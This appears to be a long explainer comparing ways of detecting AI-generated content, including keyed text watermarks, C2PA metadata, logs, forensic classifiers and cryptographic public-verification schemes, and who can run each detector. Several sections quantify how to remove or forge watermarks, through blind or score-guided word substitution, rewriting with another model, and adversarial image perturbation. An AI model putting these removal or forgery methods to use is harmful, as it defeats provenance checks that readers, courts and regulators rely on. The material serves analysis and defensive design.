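# Who can detect AI-generated content: private and public detection compared

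## How AI output is identified and who holds the means

Provenance detection tests whether a text, image, sound or video came from, or passed through, a particular AI system. It usually depends on something the system's provider did beforehand, such as working a hidden pattern into the output. Suppose Claude, Anthropic's AI system, writes a paragraph and a user pastes it into an email. The paragraph looks like any other, but its word choices carry a statistical pattern. Anthropic holds the secret number, or key, behind the pattern, so it can work out how likely it is that Claude had a part in the writing, while the person who receives the email cannot. Most people are in the recipient's position, as Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, and the AI companies keep their detectors and keys under tight control.

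Marking AI-generated content spread quickly in 2026 because of the European Union's AI Act. Since August 2 of that year, the Act has required providers that serve the EU market to mark such content in machine-readable form. Anthropic, in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), gives the Act as its reason for marking text, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own text marking in October under the same rules. A mark is useful only to those who can test for it. Detection is private if only the provider can run the detector, restricted if the provider also lets approved outsiders, such as regulators or researchers, query it, and public if anyone can check.

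### Four means of identification

*Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024), a guide for the Brookings Institution, compares the four main ways that providers and others can recognise AI output. These methods differ in who can use them before anyone decides about access.

A watermark is an imperceptible pattern built into content, which a matching detector can find. In text, the pattern lies in the choice of words. Images have more room for a pattern. One method from the University of Maryland hides it in the random static from which an image generator starts, and the detector runs the generation backwards to recover that static. The watermark stays in the content when someone copies it. Testing for it requires the detection key, the secret value that determines the pattern, so by default only the provider can do it.

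Signed metadata is a record of origin attached to a file, usually in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which camera makers and photo-editing software also use. The provider signs the record with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* offers a free checker for these records, and any other C2PA-aware tool can read them. However, the record can be lost. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, format changes, resizing and screenshots among the causes, which is why OpenAI's images carry both C2PA metadata and SynthID, a watermark developed by Google. Text pasted into an email has no metadata because there is no file to attach it to.

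With log lookup, the provider keeps a record of what its system produced, or of fingerprints (short codes computed from the content), and compares a questioned item with that record. This doesn't require altering the output. Only the provider has the log, so only it can run the search. *SoK* (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), a survey of watermarking research, identifies three obstacles. First, the log takes a lot of storage, and searching across companies requires coordination. Second, the log could expose people's private exchanges with the system. Third, when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, the output of copies running on other people's machines isn't logged.

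Forensic detectors are classifiers that look for traces of AI generation without relying on any deliberate mark. Companies such as Pangram and GPTZero sell them, and they need no help from the AI provider. In text, the traces include habits of phrasing, and Anthropic mentions that AI models tend to overuse the word "quietly". These traces shift with every new model, and Zhao and colleagues note that measured error rates hold only for the samples tested. OpenAI released a forensic classifier in January 2023 that caught 26% of the AI-written passages in a hard test set, according to its *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), and withdrew it that July for low accuracy. Newer products do far better. Epoch AI tested versions of Pangram and GPTZero from June 2026 and found that each missed only about a tenth of AI passages written to imitate human authors. *Synthetic Text Detection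 in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that forensic detectors did better than watermark detectors on short texts but worse when single words were swapped. Most forensic detectors report only that an AI wrote a text, not which company's AI it was.

When people copy plain text from place to place, only a watermark both stays with the words and points to a particular provider. By default, outsiders cannot read it.

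### How a keyed text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every candidate a probability, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. In Anthropic's example, "overcast" and "grey" are both likely after "The weather today was cold and", while "sugary" is not. The watermark relies on the fact that the choice among likely words rarely matters to the reader.

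The green-list watermark, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, is the easiest design to follow. Before each word, the generator feeds the detection key and the preceding word into a pseudorandom function, a calculation whose results look random but are always the same for the same inputs. The generator uses the result to divide the vocabulary into two halves, one of them favoured, so the division changes with the preceding word. It then raises the weight of the favoured words a little and draws a word as usual. If the two halves start out equally likely and the generator multiplies the favoured weights by 1.78, it draws a favoured word 64% of the time instead of 50%.

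The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model or the user's prompt. It goes through the passage, recomputes each division of the vocabulary, and counts how many words fall in the favoured half.

Take a passage of 200 words. In unmarked text each word has an even chance of being favoured, so the expected count is 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.07. Say the detector counts 128. That is 28 above expectation, or

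z = (128 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 3.96

standard deviations. The probability of a count at least this high in unmarked text is about 0.00004, or 4 in 100,000. (The sum treats the words as independent trials. Repeated phrases break that assumption, and a careful detector counts them once.)

With the wrong key, the same count falls back to about 100, as it would for a passage that a person wrote, because the divisions are unrelated to the ones the generator used. An outsider who guesses at keys therefore cannot detect the watermark, and neither can a rival provider, whose detector uses another key and perhaps another method. Srinivasan concludes that each developer can build a detector only for its own watermark, so someone who wants to know whether any AI wrote a passage has to try the detectors one after another. Watermarking does not automatically provide interoperability, the ability to check content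 against several providers' marks through one tool or procedure.

The arithmetic also explains why short passages are hard to identify. At the same rate of 64%, a passage of 50 words has 32 hits where chance would give 25, and about 2% of unmarked passages have a count that high. At 400 words, the equivalent proportion is around one in a hundred million. But detection depends on the number of free choices, and some text offers few. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only "Mathematica" fits. If that word has a probability of 99% and is outside the favoured half, multiplying the other weights by 1.78 still leaves the favoured words with less than a 2% chance. Computer code, mathematics and lightly proofread human writing all carry a weak signal for this reason.

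Leaning towards one half of the vocabulary biases the writing slightly. Deployed schemes can avoid this on average by leaving the model's probabilities unchanged and replacing only the source of randomness. Claude's watermark, a version of the SynthID-Text method that Google DeepMind published in 2024, works this way. According to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, if "huge" has a 70% chance at some point in a sentence, the key still selects it about 70% of the time over many contexts.

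A text can follow the model's own probabilities and still carry a detectable pattern. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed one way to do this in 2022, and the French company Mistral uses it in the watermark it describes in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. The key and the preceding words assign each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1. The generator raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the word's probability, and picks the word with the highest result. A word with probability p is picked in exactly that share of cases, but the picked words tend to have high values of r. Their average r is 1/(1 + p), which is 0.67 for a word that had an even chance and 0.5, the same as in unmarked text, for a word that had no alternative. The detector checks whether the values of r are too high overall, whereas the green-list detector counts words on the green list. OpenAI's method, textGrain,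 combines elements of both designs, according to *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026).

Some writers object to any interference with word choice. The technology commentator John Gruber, for example, attacked Claude's watermark for adulterating the text. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson replied that a user cannot tell pseudorandom choices from truly random ones, and that no "original document" exists before the model chooses its words. He thinks a much better objection is that watermarks are easy to remove.

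### Errors, removal and forgery

The detector flags a passage as marked if its count of hits reaches a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of marked content that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. In the example, flagging every 200-word passage with 117 or more hits gives a false positive rate of about 1% and, if marked passages average 128 hits, a detection rate of about 95%. Raising the threshold to 122 lowers the false positive rate to roughly 0.1% and the detection rate to 83%.

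A detection rate therefore means little without the corresponding false positive rate. OpenAI reports its text results at a target false positive rate of 1% (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*), while Mistral reports at 0.1%, so the two companies' detection rates can't be compared directly. At a 1% rate, a school that checked 10,000 unmarked essays would see about 100 of them flagged, and Srinivasan doubts that this rate is good enough for education or spam filtering.

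Tampering, like chance, can cause detection errors. Removal means changing marked content until the detector no longer flags it. In the green-list example, each replaced word affects two tests, its own and that of the next word, whose green list depended on it. The chance of a hit in each affected test falls from 64% to 50%, so one replacement lowers the expected count by 0.28 on average. Someone who doesn't know which words carry the mark would have to replace about 43 of the 200 words, well spread out, to bring the expected count from 128 down to 116, just under the lower threshold. Raschka, a machine learning researcher, similarly says of Claude that a remover who doesn't know which positions carry the mark has to change many words, which may make the text worse. It is less work to have another model without a watermark rewrite the whole passage.

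Forgery is the opposite of removal. It makes content test as if it came from a provider's system when it did not. A forger might want to discredit a genuine text or blame a particular company for a harmful one. In early 2024 Srinivasan thought removal was the more likely attack and called the importance of forgery speculative. But forgery matters more as people give more weight to a positive result. Zhao and colleagues list helping to settle whether a model produced harmful content attributed to it as one benefit of watermarks, but a watermark that others can forge is no use for that.

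Signed metadata can be removed with a screenshot, but forging it requires the provider's private signing key. A text watermark takes more work to remove but can be easier to forge, depending on who has the detection key.

### Degrees of access

Watermarks and logs start out private, meaning that only the provider can use them to test a text. As long as they stay private, an outsider who suspects a text is AI-generated has to ask the provider and trust its answer, because nobody else can confirm the result or measure how often the detector is wrong.

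In restricted detection, only approved users can use the detector. They submit content and receive a result, while the key stays on the provider's machines. Anthropic and OpenAI both handle text this way as of December 2026. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, eligible users of Claude's detector include regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. The provider decides whom to approve and knows who is asking. Someone reading an email still can't check it unless an approved organisation is willing to do so for them.

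Public detection comes in two forms. In the first, the provider hosts a service open to all, such as the web page where OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio. The provider again keeps the key and can limit queries or close the service, and users have to hand over the content they want to check. In the second, people run the detector themselves, as they already can to verify C2PA metadata. They need no permission, the content stays on their own machines, and the provider cannot take the detector back. The detector can also keep working if the provider shuts down, a possibility that Srinivasan thinks policymakers should plan for.

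Opening a watermark detector to the public may help people who tamper with marked text as much as people who check for it. In the simple design above, the same key marks and tests text, so anyone who receives the detector with its key can look up which words count as hits. If suitable synonyms exist, they can then lower the count from 128 to 116 with at most a dozen well-chosen replacements, instead of about 43 blind ones. They can also forge the mark by writing a text made up largely of favoured words. A hosted service reveals less, but a patient user can change a word, resubmit the text and keep the changes that lower the score. This is slower if the service answers only yes or no. Srinivasan therefore suggests that watermarks may resist removal and forgery better when some of their details stay secret.

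Tampering is one argument for keeping a detector closed, but OpenAI gives a different one. Rijo reports that the company is keeping its text detector off the public web at launch because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The concern is that honest users will read too much into a result, which a better-protected key would not prevent. But a closed detector leaves the public dependent on the provider's account of its own system, and Srinivasan expects people to trust a tool more readily when it does not require them to trust a third party.

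How to weigh these considerations depends on the use and the technology. A regulator investigating one incident may need only a few dozen reliable answers, so restricted access could be enough, but a company filtering billions of documents before training a model cannot apply for each check. The technology matters because the ability to test for a mark helps people tamper with it only in some designs. Anyone can verify a digital signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one. That separation is much harder to achieve with a watermark inside the text itself.

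## Designing a detector that outsiders can use or trust

A provider can let outsiders test for its watermark by giving them anything from a yes-or-no answer to the secret key. The more the provider shares, the less outsiders have to rely on it, but the easier the watermark becomes to remove or forge. Cryptographers have tried to avoid this trade-off. Some of their designs let anyone check a watermark with a public key. In others, the provider keeps the key but must prove that it ran the test honestly.

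### Hosted detectors

A provider can share as little as a yes-or-no verdict, as OpenAI does for text. The user then has to trust that the provider applied the right key and reported the true result. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, give the example of a company accused in court of generating an inappropriate text. The court can hardly rely on that company to say whether the text carries its watermark. The user also has to send the provider the text, even if it is private, such as a summary of their medical record.

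A detector's verdict reveals little about the watermark. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can mainly use it to learn when to stop editing, but not which words to edit.

A score is more useful to honest users, who can tell a borderline result from an overwhelming one and choose a threshold that suits their purpose. But it also lets a patient user work out which words carry the mark. Take the 200-word passage from the green-list example, with 128 favoured words. The detector reports a p-value of 3.7 in 100,000, which is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. The user deletes the last word and submits the text again. If the p-value rises to 4.8 in 100,000, the deleted word was a favoured one, and if it falls to 2.7 in 100,000, it was not. By working backwards through the passage, the user can classify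 every word in about 200 queries. Milis and colleagues therefore treat a detector that returns p-values much like one that returns a score for every word.

### Copies of the secret key

If outsiders have a copy of the detection key, they can check text without the provider seeing it or misreporting the result. But they can also forge the mark. Fairoze and colleagues point out that an attacker could then produce so much marked text that no AI wrote that a positive result would no longer be evidence of AI authorship.

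Giving the key only to a few approved outsiders reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a provider has to show its key to a court and an eavesdropper there obtains it. The provider cannot recall a leaked key, and switching to a new one doesn't protect text it has already marked.

A key may also link a text to a user's account, not just to the system that produced it. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a watermark that encodes an identifier for the user's account, so that a provider could trace messages from a romance scammer, for example. The design has two keys for each bit of the identifier, one for 0 and one for 1. Anyone who held all the keys could read the identifier and link texts from the same account, even without knowing who owns the account.

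Milis and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the provider publishes one of two keys and keeps the other to check for tampering. Ideally, though, being able to test for a mark would not help anyone make or remove one. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, relates this to Kerckhoffs's principle of 1883, that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. Ordinary watermarks do not meet this standard. One group of researchers trained two neural networks, one to mark text and one to detect the mark, so that the provider could publish only the detector. Duan and colleagues object that an attacker could use the published network to train another that removes the mark. Digital signatures separate detecting from marking more firmly.

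### A signature hidden in the text

Fairoze and colleagues hide a digital signature in the wording of the text. The provider keeps a private signing key and publishes the matching public key. The model first writes a short opening block as usual, 16 characters long in the more compact version they tested. The generator then hashes this block, turning it into a short code that changes unpredictably if even one character changes, and signs the hash with the private key. The resulting signature is 328 bits long.

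Next, the generator hides the signature in the text that follows, one bit at a time. The model writes another 16 characters, and the generator hashes them to a single bit. If this bit equals the first bit of the signature, the characters stay. If not, the generator discards them and has the model write that stretch again. Each try has about an even chance of matching, so each bit takes about two tries on average. The generator repeats this for each remaining bit of the signature.

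Before any of this, it scrambles the signature with a second hash of the opening block. The bits to match then look random, so the matching doesn't favour any kind of wording. Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody without the public key can tell the result from the model's ordinary output, as long as every block leaves the model enough choice. In their test, GPT-4 Turbo gave marked and unmarked texts about the same scores.

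Some passages have only one natural continuation, like the one ending in "Principia" that only "Mathematica" could complete. If that continuation produces the wrong bit, the generator could keep trying forever. Fairoze and colleagues solve this with an error-correcting code, whose redundant bits let a reader reconstruct the signature even if a few bits are wrong. When the generator gets stuck, it keeps the closest match and moves on. In the experiments, lengthening the string from 328 to 360 bits allowed for two such errors.

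Detection requires only the text and the public key. The detector hashes the blocks to read off the bits, unscrambles them, corrects the errors and checks whether the result is a valid signature on the opening block. If the signature's starting point is unknown, the detector tries one position after another. With a known starting point, a check took about 0.01 seconds. Users can do this on their own machines, so the provider learns nothing about the text. They don't have to choose a threshold either, because the chance that unmarked text contains a valid signature is negligible. They still have to trust that the public key belongs to the provider.

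Forging the mark on an entirely new text would require a valid signature on an opening block that the provider never signed. Fairoze and colleagues prove that anyone who could do this could also break the underlying signature scheme, which cryptographers consider infeasible.

But the proof guarantees only that a text which passes the test has at least one block in common with genuine output, so it doesn't rule out forgery. The signature covers only the opening block, and anyone with the public key can compute the hashes that hide it. A forger could copy an opening block and its signature from genuine output, then have another model write different text whose blocks hash to the same bits. This text would pass although the provider's model wrote only its first 16 characters. Duan and colleagues likewise warn that attackers could fake the mark by exploiting the scheme's reliance on features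 of the text.

The scheme also needs long texts. At one bit per 16 characters, the 328-bit signature takes up 5,248 characters, or about 1,000 tokens (close to 900 words). With blocks of 32 characters, Fairoze and colleagues needed about 2,000 tokens. Hiding more bits in each block would shorten the text, but every added bit doubles the number of tries. At eight bits per block, the signature would fit into 656 characters, but the model would have to write each block 256 times on average, and many 16-character stretches don't have that many natural alternatives.

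Changing one letter per signature is usually enough to remove the mark, whereas blindly removing the green-list watermark took about 43 replacements in 200 words. Each hash covers its own block and all earlier blocks of the signature, so one changed letter makes that bit and every later one random. The error correction can repair two wrong bits but not a hundred. Changing the opening block is just as damaging, because the signature no longer matches it.

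A long text can contain several signatures, and only one has to survive for detection to work. Fairoze and colleagues guarantee detection if a continuous stretch of text twice as long as a signature remains unaltered, which is about 2,000 tokens in the compact version. They settled for this weak form of robustness partly because other researchers had proved that no watermark can withstand every rewriting that preserves the meaning. They recommend the scheme for long outputs that nobody is likely to tamper with.

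Theorists have since tried to relax the requirement for exact copies. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) defines robustness and unforgeability together, by how close a passage must be to the original output, and extends both definitions to public keys. But as of October 2026, Milis and colleagues knew of no cryptographic design that was robust, fast and publicly verifiable.

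### The same problem in images

A signature is valid only for the exact data the provider signed, but a useful image watermark has to survive resizing or compression. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2025) studies whether an image watermark can meet both requirements.

The first version isn't robust. An image file stores the strength of each colour in each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. The provider leaves out the last binary digit of every number, signs what remains, then writes the signature into those last digits. No number changes by more than 1, so the picture looks the same, and anyone with the public key can verify the signature. But ordinary compression alters the last digits and destroys the signature.

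The robust version replaces the exact hash with a robust embedding, a list of numbers computed by a neural network. The list stays nearly the same when someone compresses or crops the image but is different for a different image. The provider signs the list, then hides both the list and the signature in the image with an ordinary image watermark. The detector extracts them and verifies the signature with the public key. It also computes a new list from the image and compares it with the signed one. The image has to contain the signed list because the new list is only similar to it, and a signature is valid only for the exact list that was signed.

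Fairoze and colleagues prove that the construction works under these conditions:

- The embedding matches an image with its permitted alterations, and an attacker cannot find a different image that also matches.
- The watermark remains readable after the permitted alterations and has room for the signature and the list. In symbols, c ≥ δ + n, where c is the watermark's capacity, δ the length of the signature and n the length of the list, all in bits.
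- Nobody can forge the signature.
- Adding the watermark is itself an alteration that the embedding tolerates.

The finished mark survives any alteration that both the embedding and the watermark survive. To forge it, an attacker would have to forge a signature or find a different image that matches a signed list. The robustness guarantee covers only ordinary handling, and Fairoze and colleagues know of no scheme that prevents deliberate removal once attackers have the detector.

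Existing embeddings do not meet the first condition. A public detector has to include the neural network, so attackers can calculate which small changes to a picture will shift its embedding in the direction they want. Fairoze and colleagues tested several networks on photographs, altered copies and unrelated pictures. One of the best, SSCD, separated copies from unrelated pictures with a score of 0.986, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. After the researchers changed the pictures by at most 4 of the 255 steps in each colour value, the score fell to 0.057. SSCD now nearly always rated the unrelated pictures as more similar to the originals than the copies were. DINOv2, which scored 0.990 before the attack, held up better, but the researchers could break every network they tried.

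A forger could therefore take the signed list from a genuine image and hide it in another picture, altered to match the list. Apple had a similar problem in 2021, when it put its NeuralHash network on users' devices to detect images of child sexual abuse. Researchers soon found ways to make different images match.

Limited space in the watermark is a smaller obstacle. At the usual security level, even a compact signature takes 384 bits, while TrustMark, a publicly available image watermark, holds at most about 200. The watermark could instead carry a reference to a database that stores the signature and the list, but then nobody can check an image while the database is offline. Fairoze and colleagues expect capacities to grow and consider the embeddings the main barrier. They think the same analysis applies to audio and video.

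### Proving that a private test was honest

No public-key watermark yet withstands ordinary editing, so other researchers leave the key with the provider and try to make its detection results trustworthy. Duan and colleagues' system, PVMark, uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Cryptographers had proposed using such proofs for watermark detection by 2000.

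The provider first publishes a commitment, a hash that fixes its key without revealing it. When someone questions a text, the provider runs the detector and announces the count of favoured words, along with a proof that the committed key gives this count. In the green-list example, the proof would show that the key puts 128 of these 200 words in the favoured half. Anyone can verify the proof and calculate how unlikely the count would be by chance. The provider cannot disown a text by testing it with a different key, because the proof would then fail.

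PVMark constructs the proof by translating the whole test into equations: hashing each word with the key, comparing the result with a threshold and adding up the hits. Some steps of ordinary watermarks are hard to express this way. Duan and colleagues therefore count a word as favoured if its hash falls below a fixed number, instead of shuffling the vocabulary to divide it, and replace common hash functions with ones designed for such proofs. A provider has to build these changes into its watermark before it marks any text.

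Duan and colleagues measured proof times and sizes on a server with 256 GB of memory. For a text of 2,000 tokens, preparing and producing the proof took about 30 seconds with the green-list watermark and 175 seconds with SynthID-Text, the method on which Claude's watermark is based. Verifying a proof took less than two seconds, and the proofs for 200-token texts were between 0.8 and 14 kilobytes. These times are practical for a court case, but at 175 seconds each, a million texts would occupy one such server for five and a half years.

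*Robust and Secure Code Watermarking for Large Language Models via ML/Crypto Codesign* (2025) applies the idea to code, with a proof that a neural network finds the provider's watermark in a program.

PVMark doesn't make detection public, because outsiders still need the provider to run the test. The provider can refuse, and it sees the text. Every proof also includes the count, so a user who obtained proofs for many slightly different versions of a text could learn as much as they could from a hosted detector that returns scores.

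*VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also hides the text from the provider. It is meant for an organisation that wants to check its own confidential documents. The organisation counts the favoured words itself and needs the provider only to apply the key to each word and its context. In simplified form, the organisation converts a word and its context into a number h, chooses a secret random exponent r, and sends the provider h^r. The provider raises this to the power of its key k and returns h^(rk). The organisation then cancels out r to get h^k, which determines whether the word is favoured. The provider learns only how many random-looking numbers the organisation sent, and the organisation does not learn k.

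The provider's answers come with a proof that it used the key it committed to in a signed public record, so the organisation would notice if it used another. The organisation can later show the text and the exchange to a reviewer, who can confirm the result without asking the provider. With a threshold meant to flag one unmarked text in 100,000, VOW detected 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and flagged six out of a million unmarked ones.

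The weakness of this approach is that the organisation learns exactly which words are favoured. A dishonest user could use this knowledge to assemble a text that passes, and Luan and colleagues did this with all three green-list detectors they evaluated. They also note that the signed record does not prove that the provider marks its output as promised. Someone has to collect and test samples of the output to find out. PVMark's commitment has the same limitation.

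### Signatures in a registry

In *DHMARK*, Fu, Qian and colleagues (2026) return to the goal of letting anyone run the test. They distinguish public detection, which anyone can perform with public information, from public verifiability, which also requires that only authorised parties can create the evidence. A watermark with a published secret key, for example, is publicly detectable but not publicly verifiable. Duan and colleagues instead call a private test publicly verifiable if outsiders can confirm that the provider ran it correctly.

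DHMark stores the signature in a public registry instead of in the text. The provider chooses a 32-bit number for a text, signs it together with a description of the context, and publishes the record. The number determines the answers to 96 yes-or-no questions about whether the sum of three particular bits is odd. Each candidate word counts as a vote on one question, and the generator favors words that vote for the right answer. The verifier takes the majority vote on each question and looks for a signed record that matches enough of the answers. A text of 2,000 tokens provides about 20 votes per question, so editing a few words rarely changes the outcome.

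Fu and colleagues tested texts of this length from 30 prompts. They detected all 30 unedited texts, and 29 of 30 after randomly deleting or replacing a tenth of the tokens. At 500 tokens, random deletion lowered the number detected to 24. They did not test paraphrasing. The generator needed 3.24 tries per token on average, and at about 27% of positions it fell back on the model's ordinary choice.

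None of the 90 texts that should have failed the test passed it, either at the default threshold of 50% or at the 30% threshold that Fu and colleagues also tried. This is hard to reconcile with the published rule. Unmarked text should agree with any given record on about half of the questions, so it should pass at 50% about half the time and at 30% almost always.

The theorem that limits false positives applies only to thresholds above 50%. Even then, every record in the registry adds another chance of an accidental match. If a text yields answers to 90 questions and the threshold is 70%, the theorem limits the chance of matching one particular record to

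e^(−2 × 90 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.0007.

For 1,000 records, the limit on the risk is about 75%, which guarantees very little. The actual risk is roughly 10%, but a large provider would sign far more than 1,000 records. A verifier who knows the context can skip most of the records, but the context includes the prompt, which someone who finds a text online usually doesn't know.

DHMark's prototype also has only a placeholder for a crucial component, a method that lets anyone check a word's vote without the provider's secret. Even with such a method, a forger could find the vote of any word by trying all 192 combinations of question and answer, then choose words that support a record already in the registry. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that nobody can create evidence for a record that the provider never signed. By their own definition, this guarantee is closer to public detection than to public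 verifiability.

### The designs compared

| Design | What outsiders must trust | Forgery resistance | Durability under editing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted detector, yes or no | The provider's test and answer; it sees the content | Good while the key stays secret | That of the watermark; answers show an attacker when to stop | One quick test per query |
| Hosted detector with scores | The provider's test and answer; it sees the content | Weaker, because scores reveal favoured words | Weaker against edits guided by scores | One quick test per query |
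| Copied secret key | Everyone else who holds the key | None against key holders | A few targeted edits remove the mark | Very low; works offline |
| Signature hidden in text | That the public key is the provider's | New signatures infeasible; old ones reusable | One changed letter usually destroys a signature | 1,000 to 2,000 tokens per signature; repeated sampling |
| Signed embedding in an image | That the public key is the provider's | Fails with current embeddings | Ordinary handling, in theory | At least 384 hidden bits plus the embedding, or a database |
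| PVMark | That the provider marks its output and agrees to test; it sees the content | Good while the key stays secret, but proofs reveal counts | That of the watermark | 30 to 175 seconds per 2,000-token proof; under 2 seconds to verify |
| VOW | That the provider marks its output and agrees to answer; it does not see the content | Weak against users of the service | Paraphrasing weakens the mark substantially | One keyed calculation per distinct word and context |
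| DHMark | The signed registry; the public check is still a placeholder | New records infeasible; existing ones reusable | 29 of 30 texts detected after 10% random changes; paraphrasing untested | 3.24 tries per token; a registry and knowledge of the context |

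## Testing how well detectors hold up and what opening them costs

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all mark text with secret keys, and public-key designs remain prototypes. The case for keeping a detector private therefore depends on how reliably it finds the mark after ordinary handling and how much easier removal and forgery become once outsiders can use it.

### Text watermarks

OpenAI released test results for its text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Rijo reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. The rates were substantially lower in mathematics, which leaves less choice of words.

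Editing a text lowered the detection rate more than shortening it did. 樊 (2026) reports in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* that OpenAI's detector caught 92% of unedited 400-token texts, 66% after testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and 17% after they replaced a quarter. Li Xiang, lead author of OpenAI's technical report, told 樊 that the watermark mainly catches people who paste AI text without changing it. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

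Each edit to a watermarked text can disrupt several of the detector's tests, because the test for each token also depends on the tokens before it. TextSeal, a watermark that Meta released in 2026, combines the key with the previous three tokens, so changing one token spoils the test for that token and the next three. If someone changes a tenth of the tokens at random, about 66% of the tests (0.9⁴) remain intact, and if they change a quarter, about 32% (0.75⁴) do.

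A stronger watermark would make a model's answers less varied. If the key alone determined each word, people who asked the same question would tend to get the same answer, so providers leave part of each choice to chance. 樊 gives a simplified example in which a model is equally likely to call the weather warm or cold. Half of the possible keys give "warm" a 70% chance, and the other half give it 30%. The average across all keys is still 50%, but someone who knows the key can predict the word better than chance.

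In *TextSeal2*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) prove that a watermark which preserves the model's probabilities cannot yield more evidence per token than the randomness it removes. In the weather example, the key turns an even choice, which has 1 bit of randomness, into a 70:30 choice, which has 0.88, so each word yields 0.12 bits of evidence on average. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 10 bits, or 84 such words. If the key fully determined each word, each would yield 1 bit and 10 words would be enough.

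Sander and colleagues at Meta also compared several watermarks on Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). Mistral made a similar comparison in December 2026.

| Test run by | Watermark | Text | Target false positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, as reported by Rijo | textGrain | 200 tokens, psychology | 1% | About 80% |
| OpenAI, as reported by Rijo | textGrain | 400 tokens, psychology | 1% | About 95% |
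| Sander and colleagues | textGrain | 200-token answers | 0.1% | 89% |
| Sander and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 200-token answers | 0.1% | 89% |
| Sander and colleagues | TextSeal2 | 200-token answers | 0.1% | 91% |
| Mistral | Keyrings | 256-token outputs | 0.1% | 91–95% |

Each company found its own watermark at least as good as its rivals'. OpenAI reports that textGrain matched or exceeded the alternatives it tried, but gives no figures. In Meta's test, TextSeal2 matched or beat every other scheme, while in Mistral's test, Keyrings beat TextSeal2. The differences on unedited text are small, and in Meta's test the margins of error overlap.

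textGrain did better in Meta's test than in OpenAI's, even though Meta's threshold was ten times stricter. This is probably because the two companies used different models and texts, and perhaps different strengths of the mark. A rate measured on an open-weight model is therefore a poor guide to how the method performs in a commercial product.

Detection also depends on how a provider runs its model. Many providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, keeps those that fit and replaces the first that doesn't. The replacements made up about a third of the text in Meta's experiments, and in most schemes they carry a weaker mark or none. Speculative decoding lowered the detection rate for SynthID-Text from 89% to 50%, and for textGrain to 67%. OpenAI's own procedure kept textGrain at 84% but generated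 about 5% fewer tokens per round. TextSeal2, which Meta designed for speculative decoding, stayed at 89%. Google's Gemini and Claude both use SynthID-Text, but their rates may differ from 50% because their providers may not combine the watermark with speculative decoding the way Sander and colleagues did.

Some schemes also remain detectable after heavier editing than others. In *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, two researchers at the University of Pennsylvania calculate how much of a watermark must survive for any detector to find it in a long text. Let n be the number of tokens and Δ the probability that the model picks something other than its most likely token. The surviving share must exceed roughly 1/√(nΔ) for Aaronson's scheme and 1/(Δ√n) for textGrain. In a text of 10,000 tokens with Δ = 0.1, this is about 3% for Aaronson's scheme and 10% for textGrain, ignoring constant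 factors. The researchers attribute the difference to how textGrain links words to the key. They construct another scheme that preserves as much randomness as textGrain and remains detectable where textGrain does not.

A better detector can make up for some of these losses, even for text already in circulation. On the same TextSeal outputs, Mistral's detector found more marked answers than Meta's official one.

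Outsiders can check some of these results more fully than others. Meta's code and the Qwen models are public, so anyone can repeat Meta's comparison. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which will let others test the method, but they need OpenAI's approval to test the detector it runs with its secret key. An approved researcher could submit passages of known origin and count the errors. Confirming a false positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 10,000 unmarked passages, and confirming a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 points would take about 100,000.

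### Image watermarks

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames. One neural network adds a faint pattern to an image, and another checks for it. Because the marking happens after generation, the system works with any image generator, including other companies'.

The Google DeepMind team tested SynthID-O, the version that Google offers to partners, against other published watermarking methods. They set each detector to a false positive rate of 0.1% and measured the average share of marked images it missed after alterations that imitated everyday handling, such as compression, changes of geometry and image effects. Human raters judged how often each watermark left visible flaws. SynthID-O missed the fewest images and left visible flaws least often.

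This kind of average depends on which alterations the testers include. Gowal and colleagues selected and tuned theirs by hand, and they note that researchers don't agree on a standard set. They consider perfect security against deliberate attacks impossible and try to make such attacks difficult and expensive, for instance by limiting how many queries a user can send.

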